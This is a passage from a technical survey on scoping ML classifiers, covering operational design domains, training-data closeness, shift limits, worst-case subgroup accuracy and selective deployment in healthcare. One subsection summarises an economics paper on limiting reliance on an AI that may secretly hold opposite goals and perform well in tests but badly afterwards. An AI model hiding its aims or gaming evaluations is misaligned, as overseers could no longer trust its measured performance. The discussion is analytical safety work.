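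Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues (2024), in *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions*, defined the scope at both levels for a camera system that detects intruding drones. At the system level, they allow drones with two or four rotors, between 0.5 and 1 metre in size, from 6 am to 10 pm, in sunny or slightly cloudy weather. The model receives only pixels, so they translated these conditions into properties of the image. For example, the drone must cover between 20 and 400 square pixels, and the image's mean brightness must lie within a set range. They also looked for rare situations to exclude, such as distant aeroplanes, which are hard to tell from drones. One way to keep aeroplanes out of the images is to forbid installation near airports.

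Writing down the domain exposed a fault in their data. They had specified that drones could appear anywhere in the picture, but 70% of the drones in the original images were in a narrow area at the centre. They made new images with the drones in other positions, then split the enlarged collection into training and test sets. The tests of off-centre drones therefore rely partly on artificial images, which are weaker evidence than real ones.

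Learned components are hard to describe in this way. As *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) points out, engineers often use machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating conditions. Anyone who could list everything that makes a runway recognisable in a photograph might be able to write an ordinary program to find it. Limits on the system also don't correspond exactly to limits on the data. An aircraft may approach in permitted weather from a permitted angle and still produce an image unlike any in the training set. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA's approach depends on these definitions but gives no further guidance on how to produce them, so the paper proposes a standard table format.

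### Recorded attributes

The Swiss table and most operational design domains define the boundary by recorded attributes. This works best when sensors already measure everything relevant. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes an Airbus model that estimates a helicopter's weight at takeoff from 14 flight parameters, including speed, altitude and engine power. The domain is a lower and an upper limit for each parameter, and rules mark the model's output as invalid when the inputs fall outside these limits. The engineers restrict scope one parameter at a time, and may set limits narrower than the sensors' full range where data are scarce or the model performs badly.

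A short list of limits can be enough for a controlled setting. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a model that looks for defects in photographs of welds. Experts specified the image brightness, rotation of up to 30 degrees either way, and displacement of the piece by up to 5 millimetres.

Limits on recorded attributes are the easiest kind of boundary to audit, because a hospital or regulator can check them against the logs without access to the model or its training data. But a case can satisfy every limit and still be unlike anything the developers tested.

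One cause is an attribute that nobody records. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) imagine a component for takeoff whose domain covers speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Heavy cargo planes can often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff. Either the designers meant to exclude them, or they forgot about them and should have set a higher limit. Checking speed in operation would at least reveal this problem. The opposite mistake is harder to notice. Kaakai and colleagues use the term *novelty* for data inside the written domain that would have been outside it if the engineers had listed one more parameter. If the Swiss table did not mention implants, a mammogram showing one would pass every check.

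Another cause is that a recorded attribute may be only a proxy for the one that affects accuracy. The manufacturer's name is a proxy for the detector and the software that processes its images, and Blum and colleagues could not rule out image processing as a reason for the low Philips scores. If Siemens changed its processing, the files would still have "Siemens" in the manufacturer field, but the classifier might score the images differently, so the table includes the software version. In the drone detector, the number of pixels is a proxy for the drone's size and distance, and a new lens would change that relation.

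Separate limits also allow every combination of permitted values, including those with too few test cases. The Swiss study included 95 cancers on Siemens and GE machines. Dividing the women by manufacturer, five age bands and four categories of breast density gives 40 combinations, with an average of about 2.4 cancers each. That is too few to estimate sensitivity, and some combinations may have no cancers. Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to report results for combinations of groups as well as for single groups, but each added attribute leaves fewer cases per combination. A cautious developer could list the combinations with enough test cases and send all other cases to the fallback, or argue explicitly that the attributes don't interact.

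### Closeness to the training data

Another way to exclude untested combinations is to admit a case only if it resembles the training data. A version of this is well established in environmental science, where researchers often train a model on measurements from a limited number of field sites and then use it to map a whole continent, including places quite unlike any of the sites. In *Predicting into Unknown Space?*, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) proposed also mapping the model's *area of applicability*, where the error found in cross-validation can be expected to hold on average. In cross-validation, developers divide the training data into parts called folds and test the model on each fold after training it on the others.

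The method has five steps:

1. Put the input variables on a common scale by subtracting each variable's mean in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Multiply each scaled variable j by a weight wⱼ for its importance in the model. One measure of importance is how much the model's error grows when someone shuffles that variable's values at random.
3. For a new place k, find the distance to the nearest training point i, where x denotes the scaled values:

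$$d_k = \min_i \sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2\,(x_{kj} - x_{ij})^2}.$$

4. Divide by the average distance between pairs of training points, d̄, to get the *dissimilarity index*, DIₖ = dₖ/d̄. In Meyer and Pebesma's example, the nearest training point is 2.46 away and the average distance is 2.29, so the index is 1.07.
5. Calculate the same index for every training point, but measure its distance to the nearest training point in a different fold. Take a high value from the resulting list, such as the 95th percentile, as the threshold. A new place is inside the area of applicability if its index does not exceed the threshold.

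The last step links the boundary to a performance claim. Cross-validation tests the model on each fold after training it on the others, so the measured error applies to points about as far from the training data as the held-out points were. It is not evidence of the model's accuracy on points much farther away.

Meyer and Pebesma chose the 95th percentile by running 972 simulated mapping tasks in Europe. With that threshold, the error inside the area differed from the cross-validation error by only 0.002 on average, while errors outside it were considerably higher. The simulations favoured the method because the quantity to be predicted depended on climate variables in the same way everywhere, and the model had all of those variables as inputs. In real use, that relationship may differ between places (concept shift), which a distance calculated from inputs alone cannot detect.

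In *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage*, Ratsakatika, Zotta and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a classifier that finds old-growth forest from satellite data. They trained it in the Făgăraș Mountains in Romania and asked how much of the rest of the Carpathians it could cover. They set the threshold at 0.443, the upper whisker of a box plot (the third quartile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range). Within the study area, 98.4% of the forest was inside the boundary, compared with 65.0% across the Carpathians (6.44 million of 9.90 million hectares). Coverage was at least 78% at elevations between 700 and 2,000 metres but only 18.3% below 400 metres, as expected for a model trained in high mountains.

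Ratsakatika and colleagues warn that a forest inside the boundary resembles the training data, but that they have not tested the classifier's accuracy outside the study area. On a scale where guessing scores 0.21 and a perfect classifier scores 1, theirs scored 0.84 in cross-validation with folds made of separate blocks of land. It scored 0.73 when they also removed training parcels within 10 kilometres of the test fold. The lower score is probably a better guide to how well the classifier would do in forests elsewhere in the range.

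The choice of folds also moves the boundary. If field sites are clustered and the folds are random, each held-out site has close neighbours in the other folds, so both the threshold and the reported error are low. Folds made of large separate blocks usually give a wider boundary and a higher error. Because the same data can support a claim of low error over a small area or of higher error over a larger one, a threshold is hard to interpret unless the developer also reports the folds. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, cite a study of forest biomass in central Africa in which the share of variation explained ranged from 0.14 to 0.53, depending on the method of evaluation. They recommend choosing folds so that the distances between held-out and training points match the distances between the training points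 and the places where the model will be used.

Closeness to the training data is at best a rough guide to accuracy because, as Dario and colleagues point out, a model can succeed on unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones. Developers with labelled data can test how good a guide it is. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this by ranking held-out locations once by distance from the training data and once by the size of the model's error, then correlating the two rankings. If the correlation is near zero, a boundary based on distance excludes cases without making the remaining predictions more accurate.

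### Deriving operating conditions from data

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, use closeness to construct an operational design domain when experts cannot write a complete one. They treat each recorded operating condition as a point xᵢ and give it an affinity function αᵢ(x), which equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. They then combine the N functions into one:

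$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N} \big(1 - \alpha_i(x)\big).$$

A condition x has a high combined affinity if it is very near one recorded point or fairly near several. The functions are wide where recorded points are dense and narrow around isolated ones, so a single odd record does not admit a large region. If engineers know of conditions that must stay outside the scope, the method shrinks the functions that contribute most there until the affinity is below a set limit. The engineers set the threshold for admission so that it wrongly excludes no more than an acceptable share of held-back in-scope records, for example 10%.

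Christensen and colleagues tested the method on the vertical and horizontal parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, where they already knew the correct domain. They used 622,110 recorded states for the vertical part and 385,925 for the horizontal. With a 10% limit on wrong exclusions, more than 99% of the test points that the method admitted belonged to the known domain, compared with 79% (vertical) and 74% (horizontal) of all test points. However, it admitted only 59% and 46% of the points that belonged. The 10% limit applies to new states that resemble the recorded ones, and the recorded states missed large parts of the domain.

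In a separate test, the method was much better at excluding gaps in the data than a convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the recorded points. The researchers removed a region from the vertical data and measured how many points from that region each method wrongly admitted. The convex hull admitted 54.7% of them. The new method admitted 4.2%, and only 0.55% after the researchers supplied points from the region as known exclusions. This is encouraging for the problem of untested combinations, at least with a handful of measured parameters.

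But the result describes where data are dense, and Christensen and colleagues say explicitly that it does not show where operation is safe. The domain will include dangerous conditions that appear often in the records and exclude harmless ones that nobody recorded. Engineers would still need labelled cases to find out where in the domain a classifier is accurate.

A boundary based on closeness to the training data is harder for outsiders to audit than a list of limits. They need the training data or a faithful copy of the distance calculation, and often only the vendor has these. Christensen and colleagues' method at least gives the same boundary each time for the same data and settings, so an auditor with access could reproduce it. A radiologist would still find it hard to see why a particular mammogram fell just outside the boundary.

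### A permitted size of shift

A scope statement can also limit how far the whole distribution may move. This needs a batch of new cases, reference data, a measure of difference and a tolerance. *Spatial Transferability of Machine Learning Downscaling Under Varying Surface and Orographic Conditions* (2026) uses a simple measure of the overlap between two histograms. If a share p_b of the reference data and a share q_b of the new data fall in bin b, then

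$$\text{overlap} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_b |p_b - q_b|.$$

Histogram overlap ranges from 0, when the histograms have no bin in common, to 1, when they are identical. If Philips images rose from 25% to 40% of the Swiss programme's mammograms, the overlap for machine type would be 0.85. The paper also divides the range of values in the training data by the range in the test data. That ratio is a poor boundary on its own, because training values from 0 to 10 and test values from 20 to 30 give a perfect ratio of 1 even though they do not overlap.

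Histogram overlap also ignores how far the cases have moved, since a move to the next bin counts the same as a move to the most distant one. The Wasserstein distance accounts for this by measuring how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. Linnenbrink and colleagues use it to compare the distances between neighbouring training sites with the distances from new locations to their nearest training site. The result is small when the training sites are spread at random over the area to be mapped, and largest when the model must predict for a separate region.

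A limit on the size of the shift can miss a failure on a small group. If a reading centre began to receive 3% of its cases from a new hospital, the overlap for hospital would still be 0.97, even if the classifier failed on all of those cases. The limit can also be too strict, since a large shift may be harmless. A limit on a named quantity, such as the disease rate, is easier to interpret but requires knowing which quantities matter.

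An auditor can check the calculation from two histograms, without seeing individual records, but also has to know which reference data and tolerance the operator chose. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) notes that the same measurement can lead to different conclusions under different baselines and thresholds. For example, a programme that replaced its reference data every month could drift a long way without exceeding its monthly tolerance.

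Since the measure applies to a batch, the Swiss programme would still need the limits in its table to decide whether a particular woman's mammogram should go to the classifier. The programme could add a clause that names the 2022–2023 mammograms as the reference data and requires the classifier to be retested if the overlap for age or breast density falls below 0.9 in any quarter.

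## Measuring the worst case and choosing what to leave out

To decide what belongs in a written scope, developers need to know how accurate the classifier is at each site and how accurate it would be in conditions they have not yet encountered. They then have to choose what to exclude using noisy measurements.

### Accuracy by site and class

The basic measurement is a table with a row for each site and a column for each class. Staff at each site take a random sample of recent cases, establish the correct labels and work out how often the classifier is right within each class. A site's overall accuracy can hide low sensitivity, as it did for the Philips machine.

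Splitting by class leaves less data for each estimate. If Hospital E labels 60 cases and one patient in ten has the disease, its estimate of sensitivity depends on six patients. If the classifier flags four of them, the sensitivity is 67%, with a 95% interval from about 30% to 90%. E can narrow this interval by looking up extra patients whom doctors later diagnosed with the disease. Oversampling them would distort the overall accuracy but not the sensitivity, which is calculated only from patients who have the disease.

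### Sites held out of training

When a site contributes cases to both the training and the test data, the test measures accuracy at a familiar site. To estimate accuracy at a new one, developers can use cross-validation with each site as a separate fold. *Developing clinical prediction models*, a guide from 2024, calls this internal-external validation.

A model can be much less accurate at sites left out of its training data. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) works through a scenario with three medical centres that use different devices. When the training and test data mix all three, accuracy is 93%. When each centre in turn is held out, it is 89%, 80% and 61%. At the third centre, the model misses 43 of 100 positive cases and wrongly flags 35 of 100 negative ones. *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models*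 (2026) reports real results from models for diagnosing respiratory infections at seven hospitals in Sichuan, China. The average c-statistic (area under the curve) fell from 0.770 in ordinary validation to 0.684 at held-out hospitals. The seven hospitals share a surveillance protocol and laboratory workflow, so the models could well do worse at a hospital in another province.

The held-out figure is the right one for a hospital that has not yet joined, but it probably understates accuracy at a hospital already in the network. The 2024 guide recommends building the final model from all the patients' data, so the model that Hospital D uses will have learned from D's cases. To decide whether to keep D, the network should test the final model on cases from D that were not used in training.

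Three or seven sites are also a small sample of all possible sites. *Model validation in machine learning* warns that holding out each of three centres does not prove performance at a fourth. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies*, a 2019 review of models for heart disease, recommends meta-analysis, which separates chance variation within each centre from real differences between centres. This gives a more realistic range of performance for a new centre of the same sort, though the review says it does not guarantee performance at kinds of hospital that the data do not include.

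### The worst subpopulation of a given size

A table of accuracy by site can miss a failure that affects only a particular combination of site, age and equipment. Splitting the data by every combination soon leaves too few cases in each group. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, instead search all subpopulations above a minimum size for the one where the model performs worst.

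The developer chooses a set of attributes Z, such as hospital and age, and a minimum share α of the cases. Let μ(z) be the expected loss for cases with attributes z. The worst-case loss is

$$W_\alpha = \sup_{Q} \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim Q}[\mu(Z)] = \inf_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu(Z)-\eta)_+\big]\right\},$$

where Q ranges over every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the whole, and (·)₊ replaces negative values with zero. The second expression is easier to compute. It equals the average of μ over the worst α of cases, a quantity that investors know as conditional value at risk.

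In the five-hospital example, let Z be the hospital and let the loss be 1 for a wrong answer. With α = 10%, the worst subpopulation is everyone at D and E, and its error rate is 22.9%. With α = 20%, it also includes half of C's patients, and its error rate falls to 16.5%. The developer can also set a limit on the error rate and find the smallest α that meets it. For a limit of 20%, this α is about 13%. Li, Namkoong and Xia call this number a certificate of robustness. It applies only to groups above that size, so it doesn't cover E, which has 3% of the cases and an error rate of 32%.

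Limiting the search to a few attributes keeps it from simply picking out the classifier's mistakes, but makes estimation harder because the developer cannot observe μ(z), only whether the classifier was right in each case. The developer therefore splits the data in two and uses one part to train a second model that predicts the loss from Z. On the other part, the developer averages the highest predicted losses and adds a correction for the second model's errors among those cases. The developer then swaps the two parts and repeats both steps.

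Li, Namkoong and Xia tried this on four models that sort satellite photographs into 62 types of building or land use. On 11,483 images from before 2014, three of the models had an accuracy of 61% and the fourth 59%. The fourth had the lowest average loss, so a developer who went by average loss would have chosen it. A different model did best on the worst-case measure. It was based on CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images. On 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP model was the most accurate, at 56% compared with 51% to 53% for the others. On images from Africa, the region where all four models did worst, it scored 38% and the others 31% to 33%.

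So the measure identified the right model without any later images, though this is one choice among four. It didn't predict how low accuracy would fall. A developer who needed 50% accuracy in every region would have had to exclude Africa with any of the models.

*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) provides a closer check against a real new site, in a study of sepsis. It tested a model trained at one American hospital by searching 10,000 of the hospital's other patients for subpopulations in which doctors ordered a laboratory test differently. This version of the method held patients' demographics and the rate of sepsis fixed. The hospital ordered the test for 11% of patients, and a second hospital in its network ordered it for 23%. The worst subpopulation with an ordering rate of 23% contained 39% of the patients, and the model's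 estimated accuracy there roughly equalled its actual accuracy at the second hospital. Subbaswamy and colleagues concluded that the model does worse where doctors test widely instead of selectively, though even doubling the rate of testing lowered its accuracy only slightly. A scope statement could use this finding to restrict the model to sites below a set ordering rate.

(Li, Namkoong and Xia argue that the proof behind this estimator contains errors and that it does not remove bias as claimed. The agreement at the second hospital is reassuring, but it is one comparison.)

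α is hard to choose. One approach is to set it to the share of the smallest group that people already care about. In a study of warfarin doses, Li, Namkoong and Xia set α at 5% because the least represented racial group among patients aged 50 or over made up that share. At that size, the loss was up to six times the average. But smaller groups need more data. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, estimating the average over the worst fraction α of cases takes about 1/α times as many cases as estimating the overall average to the same precision, or twenty times as many for α = 5%.

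A subpopulation defined only by its share of the cases also doesn't obviously correspond to any change in the world. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, built a simple simulation of laboratory testing and looked for the 20% of patients on whom a model would perform worst. In that group, every healthy patient had the test and no sick patient did. No hospital tests this way, so a developer would gain nothing by excluding sites to guard against it.

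### A range of plausible shifts

Thams, Oberst and Sontag propose describing the change itself. Suppose O records whether a doctor orders a test, A is the patient's age and Y is 1 if the patient has the disease. The developer writes the probability of a test under a shift δ as

$$P_\delta(O=1 \mid A, Y) = \sigma\big(\eta(A,Y) + \delta_0(1-Y) + \delta_1 Y\big),$$

where η is the current log-odds of a test and σ turns log-odds into a probability. The number δ₀ raises or lowers testing of healthy patients, and δ₁ does the same for sick ones. Everything else about the patients stays as it was. The worst-case loss over all shifts up to a size λ is

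$$\sup_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \lambda} \mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\ell(f(X), Y)\big].$$

One way to estimate the loss under a given shift is to give more weight to the existing cases that the shift would make more common. The estimate becomes unreliable when a few cases get very large weights. For small shifts, Thams and colleagues instead approximate the loss by a quadratic function of δ, which they can estimate from the original data and maximise quickly.

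They tested the method on a network that guesses gender from pictures of faces. To know the true effect of each shift, they used artificial pictures and controlled how often attributes such as baldness, lipstick and glasses occurred together, with 31 numbers in δ. Over 100 simulated validation sets with λ = 2, the worst shift found by the quadratic method lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average, while the method's estimate was 86.3%. Searching by reweighting was slower and found less damaging shifts, which lowered accuracy only to 88.9%. With λ = 8, the average drop was 23 percentage points.

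Whether this network is robust therefore depends on whether 2 or 8 is the realistic range, and we can't determine that from the validation data. A shift of size 2 could be a change of 2 in the log-odds of one attribute, enough to take it from 50% to 88%. Spread evenly over all 31 numbers, it would take each from 50% to only 59%. Differences among existing sites offer some guidance. The two hospitals in the sepsis study, with overall ordering rates of 11% and 23%, differ by about 0.9 in log-odds, so a range of 1 for that attribute would cover them and a range of 8 would be unrealistic. A doctor can at least judge whether a testing rate is plausible, which is harder to do for a subpopulation size.

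Both methods only rearrange the kinds of case that developers already have. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that data from an emergency department cannot show how a model will perform in intensive care. Thams and colleagues add that their method does not readily cover changes in the images that leave the recorded attributes the same. If a manufacturer changed its image processing, neither method would have predicted the effect, and the Swiss programme would have to label new mammograms.

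### Sampling error at the five hospitals

The five-hospital example has so far treated the measured accuracies as exact. Suppose the network labelled thousands of cases at A and B but only 400 at C, 140 at D and 60 at E. If a hospital's measured accuracy is â on n cases, an approximate 95% interval is

$$\hat{a} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat{a}(1-\hat{a})/n}.$$

The network wants an accuracy of at least 0.80 everywhere in scope. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing medical AI before use, bases verdicts of pass, fail or inconclusive on intervals. Applying the same idea here gives the following results.

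| Hospital | Labelled cases | Measured accuracy | Approximate 95% interval | Verdict for a floor of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 400 | 0.90 | 0.87 to 0.93 | Pass |
| D | 140 | 0.81 | 0.74 to 0.88 | Inconclusive |
| E | 60 | 0.68 | 0.56 to 0.80 | Fail, by a hair |

If the network uses the measured accuracies, it excludes only E and covers 97% of cases. If it instead requires the lower end of the interval to reach 0.80, it also excludes D and covers 90%. Based on the measured figures, excluding D lowers average utility from 0.911 to 0.907, but it raises the accuracy that the network can vouch for at every hospital from 0.74 to 0.87.

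It could also label more cases at D, but the closer the floor is to D's true accuracy, the more cases it needs. If D's true accuracy is 0.81, it takes about 5,900 labelled cases to show that it exceeds 0.80, but only about 165 to show that it exceeds 0.75, the value of the fallback.

The case for excluding E is also less certain than it looked. The fallback's value of 0.75 lies inside E's interval, so the classifier may be better than the fallback there. Since E has only 3% of the cases, excluding it changes average utility by between a gain of 0.0057 and a loss of 0.0015. A wrong choice would therefore have little effect on the network's average, though it may matter more to E's patients.

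Requiring a high lower bound penalises hospitals for being small. A hospital where the classifier was right in 19 of 20 cases has a lower bound of about 0.76, by a formula better suited to small samples, and would fail the requirement. A network that uses lower bounds should treat an inconclusive result as a reason to collect more labels, and should report which hospitals it excluded for poor accuracy and which for lack of evidence.

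### Why the survivors look too good

Suppose ten small hospitals all have a true accuracy of 0.78. The network labels 100 cases at each and keeps the hospitals that score at least 0.80. Each has a bit more than a one-in-three chance of passing by luck, so about three or four should pass. The lowest score among them is at least 0.80 because the network dropped every hospital below that. But their true accuracy is still 0.78, and new samples would average about that.

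Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*, because options selected for their good scores tend to have scores that are too high. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which simulates the problem for randomised experiments, finds that the bias is largest when samples are small, data are noisy and options are nearly tied. When one option is clearly better, the bias is small and a correction may do more harm than good. So dropping E, which scored 13 points below D, is less of a worry than choosing among several hospitals that all scored close to 0.80.

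The simplest remedy is for the network to choose its exclusions on one sample and report the worst-case accuracy on a fresh one. *READY or Not* (2026), which concerns AI agents in companies, recommends fixing the system, the measure of loss, the tolerance and the confidence level before anyone looks at the second sample. If the network has to split one sample to get both, D is left with 70 cases for each purpose, and its interval widens to 0.72–0.90.

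Choosing a model by its performance at the test site causes the same problem. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), a set of models that predict antibiotic resistance, was tested at a hospital system held out of training. Its developers acknowledge that they had chosen among versions of the model by their performance at that same system, so the test was not independent. Splitting the data also does not help if the scores themselves are biased. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that the winner's curse can still occur when people estimate outcomes with a model, even an accurate and stable one. This would matter to a network that had almost no labels from E and predicted accuracy there from the other hospitals.

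Instead of using fresh data, the network can widen the intervals enough that all of them are likely to be correct at once. If it uses 99% intervals for five hospitals, the chance that they all contain the true accuracy is at least 95%, whichever hospitals it then decides to keep. The lower bounds become 0.86 at C and 0.72 at D. With 145 hospitals, the same correction extends each interval to about 3.6 standard errors on either side instead of 1.96. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, repeatedly resample the data to obtain bounds that hold for many groups at once. An auditor can use these bounds to flag groups where a model fails and to certify groups where it does well enough, even when the groups overlap.

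A looser correction limits the expected share of flags that are false. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) tests this in simulations with 26 groups of about 38 cases each and a target of 5%. The correction suits a network that wants to avoid excluding hospitals needlessly. It doesn't limit how many hospitals with poor accuracy go unflagged, so it can't support a guarantee about the hospitals that remain.

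### Unstable rankings across 145 hospitals

Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, shows that a ranking of groups may be of little use even with a great deal of data. The study used records of more than 250,000 intensive-care admissions, most of them from 208 American hospitals, and two models that predict death in hospital. For each of 158 groups of patients, Adu Bonsu calculated an index that rises with the group's death rate and with the difference in how well the two models rank its patients. A high value marks a group in which the choice of model matters and the stakes are high, but it does not show that either model is inaccurate.

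Only 36.5% of the groups for which Adu Bonsu could make the calculation had enough patients for a reliable test. The figure was 75% for groups defined by one attribute and zero for those defined by three. Patients aged 80 or over with heart conditions had the highest index among the groups where the models clearly differed, but with 581 patients the evidence was too weak to call the group a priority. No group qualified as a priority after a correction for multiple comparisons. In a separate simulation with 25 patients and no true difference between the models, the test indicated a difference 60.6% of the time.

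Adu Bonsu checked the ranking against the models' disagreement in a second set of patients. The rank correlation was 0.032, or practically none. The mismatch may arise partly because the index includes the death rate and the second measure doesn't, but Adu Bonsu reads it as a sign that the order of the groups depends on how one splits the data.

Across the 145 hospitals with at least 50 test patients, the index ranged from 0.032 to 0.394. Adu Bonsu takes this as a reason to repeat the audit at every hospital. Some of the range must be due to chance, since a hospital with 50 patients may have had only a handful of deaths, and the study doesn't separate chance from real differences between hospitals. Adu Bonsu lists three responses for a group that qualifies as a priority: collect more data, temporarily pull the group's estimate towards those of similar groups, or restrict the model's use until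 someone has investigated. The institution is left to choose according to its tolerance for risk. Because the rankings are so unstable, a temporary restriction while staff collect labels seems easier to defend than a permanent one.

### A rule for excluding sites

The network now has what it needs for a decision rule:

1. Exclude every site where the fallback is worth more per case than the classifier, since this costs nothing on average.
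2. Take the remaining site with the lowest accuracy, and divide the rise in worst-case accuracy from excluding it by the average utility lost.
3. Exclude the site with the best ratio, and repeat until the worst case reaches a stated floor or the next exclusion would exceed a stated budget of lost utility.
4. Measure the worst case again on fresh data.

Excluding a site raises the worst-case accuracy only if that site has the lowest accuracy. The network should therefore exclude sites in order, starting with the least accurate, and use the ratio mainly to decide when to stop. The exception is a cluster of sites with similar accuracy, which the network should judge together. If a sixth hospital had an accuracy of 0.82, dropping D alone would raise the minimum by one point, while dropping both would raise it to 0.90.

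In the original example, the network would exclude E first because the fallback appears to be better there. D comes next, with a ratio about thirty times C's. With a budget of 0.005, the network would stop after excluding D. With a floor of 0.80, it would stop before D if it used measured accuracies and after D if it used lower bounds.

It makes sense to use the lower bound for the floor and the measured accuracy for the budget. The floor is a promise about every hospital in scope, so the network should have evidence that each one meets it. The budget concerns the expected loss over all patients, and the measured accuracy gives the best estimate of that loss. The network should fix the floor and the budget before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to set the floor just below the result for whichever hospital it wants to keep.

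### A related frontier for untrusted AI

Economists have derived a similar ordering for a different danger. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026), an MIT working paper dated June 2026, considers a designer who may let an AI decide which patients to treat. Treatment is worth 1 if it works and −1 if it doesn't, and no treatment is worth 0. The designer knows each group's share of the population and the probability that treatment works in it. The AI knows exactly how patients' other characteristics relate to success. It either shares the designer's goal completely or has the opposite goal, and the designer doesn't know which.

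As safeguards, the designer can fix the fraction of each group that the AI may treat and limit how much the AI's information reveals about who will benefit. Fudenberg and Liang assume that the designer can choose these limits freely. They judge each plan by a weighted sum of its best-case payoff, when the AI and the unknown facts both favour the designer, and its worst-case payoff, when both are against the designer.

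For group g, let d be the payoff from ignoring the AI, and let b and w be the best and worst payoffs from relying on it. The trade-off is the ratio

$$\frac{b_g - d_g}{d_g - w_g},$$

the best-case gain per unit of worst-case loss. With the limits on information fixed, the designer should rely on the AI first in the group with the highest ratio, then in the next, and so on. Plotting best-case against worst-case payoff gives a line made of straight segments, with a corner wherever another group joins. At each corner the designer relies on the AI in some groups and ignores it in the rest.

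For example, treatment works for 4/9 of patients aged 18 to 39. If the AI has unlimited information and may treat 4/9 of the group, the best case is 4/9 and the worst is −4/9, a ratio of 1. Every other group also has a ratio of 1, so the designer should rely on the AI everywhere or nowhere. If instead the AI's information is too limited to identify any type of patient with less than a one-in-three chance of benefiting, and it may treat only a sixth of the group, the best case is 1/6 and the worst is −1/18, a ratio of 3.

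When the designer also chooses the best limits on information, the order in which a more cautious designer stops relying on the AI for each group depends only on how close that group's success rate is to one half. In the paper's example, the designer stops relying on it first for patients over 75 (10% success rate), then for those aged 40 to 75 (70%), and last for the youngest group.

A hospital network can borrow the idea of moving down a list of groups and stopping at a point that depends on how cautious it is. But its worst case is calculated differently from Fudenberg and Liang's. They weight each group's worst-case payoff by its size and add up the results, so withdrawing the AI from any group it could harm improves the total, and a small group has little effect. In the hospital network, group E alone determines the worst-case accuracy, even though it has only 3% of the cases.

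Their order also doesn't depend on the AI's past performance, because an AI with hidden aims could perform well in tests and badly afterwards. If a network's classifier makes ordinary errors, ranking hospitals only by how common the disease is would ignore the network's best evidence, the measured accuracies.

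## Who is left outside, and who bears the cost

When a network first drops the sites where the classifier is least accurate, it takes into account how many patients lose the classifier, but not who they are. Hospital E may serve a poor district. If the network restricts use by skin colour instead of by hospital, the patients excluded may be those whom medicine already serves worst. Bioethicists call this kind of restriction *selective deployment* and disagree about when it is acceptable.

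### The argument for selective deployment

Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024), in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, compare three options for a developer whose algorithm works badly for some patients. The developer can delay release until it works for every group, release it to everyone once it works for most, or release it only to the groups for whom it works well. Their case for the last option has five premises:

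1. Algorithms often perform worse, or less predictably, for groups that are scarce in the training data.
2. Using such an algorithm on those groups can harm them, for example by labelling a melanoma as harmless.
3. Withholding it from everyone costs lives in the groups it would serve well.
4. Leaving a group out doesn't make its members worse off, as long as their existing care continues.
5. Denying a large benefit to many people only to keep them level with a few is disproportionate. Philosophers call this *levelling down*.

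The risk of harm rules out releasing the algorithm to everyone, and the lives lost rule out waiting.

Their easier case is a University of Cambridge algorithm that predicts how women with breast cancer will fare under different treatments. Its developers used the records of almost a million women and no men. Men make up about 1% of breast cancer cases, or roughly 3,000 of the 300,000 new cases in the United States each year. Their hormones and the way the disease appears in them differ, so predictions learned from women could be inaccurate for them, and adding the few male records might have made the model worse for women too. Men with the disease are also 35% more likely than women to die of it. Vandersluis and Savulescu conclude that the developers were right to release the algorithm for women alone, because it helped women immediately without changing the care men received.

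Melanoma is a harder case, because people with dark skin have suffered injustice in medicine and outside it. In 2021 Google released DermAssist to Europeans of all skin tones. The smartphone app suggests what a skin condition might be, and the published algorithm behind it covered 26 conditions. Only 46 of the algorithm's 16,530 training samples and one of its 4,146 validation samples came from people with type VI skin, the darkest on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. Google said that it gathered more data before the launch, but it has published nothing about how the app performs in use.

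Vandersluis and Savulescu therefore ask whether Google should have offered the app only to light-skinned patients if it helped them and harmed dark-skinned ones. They think there is a strong argument that it should, along with an urgent effort to collect more data. But they would release the app to everyone, and state its accuracy for each group, if it merely sent more dark-skinned patients to specialists and more of them got effective treatment as a result.

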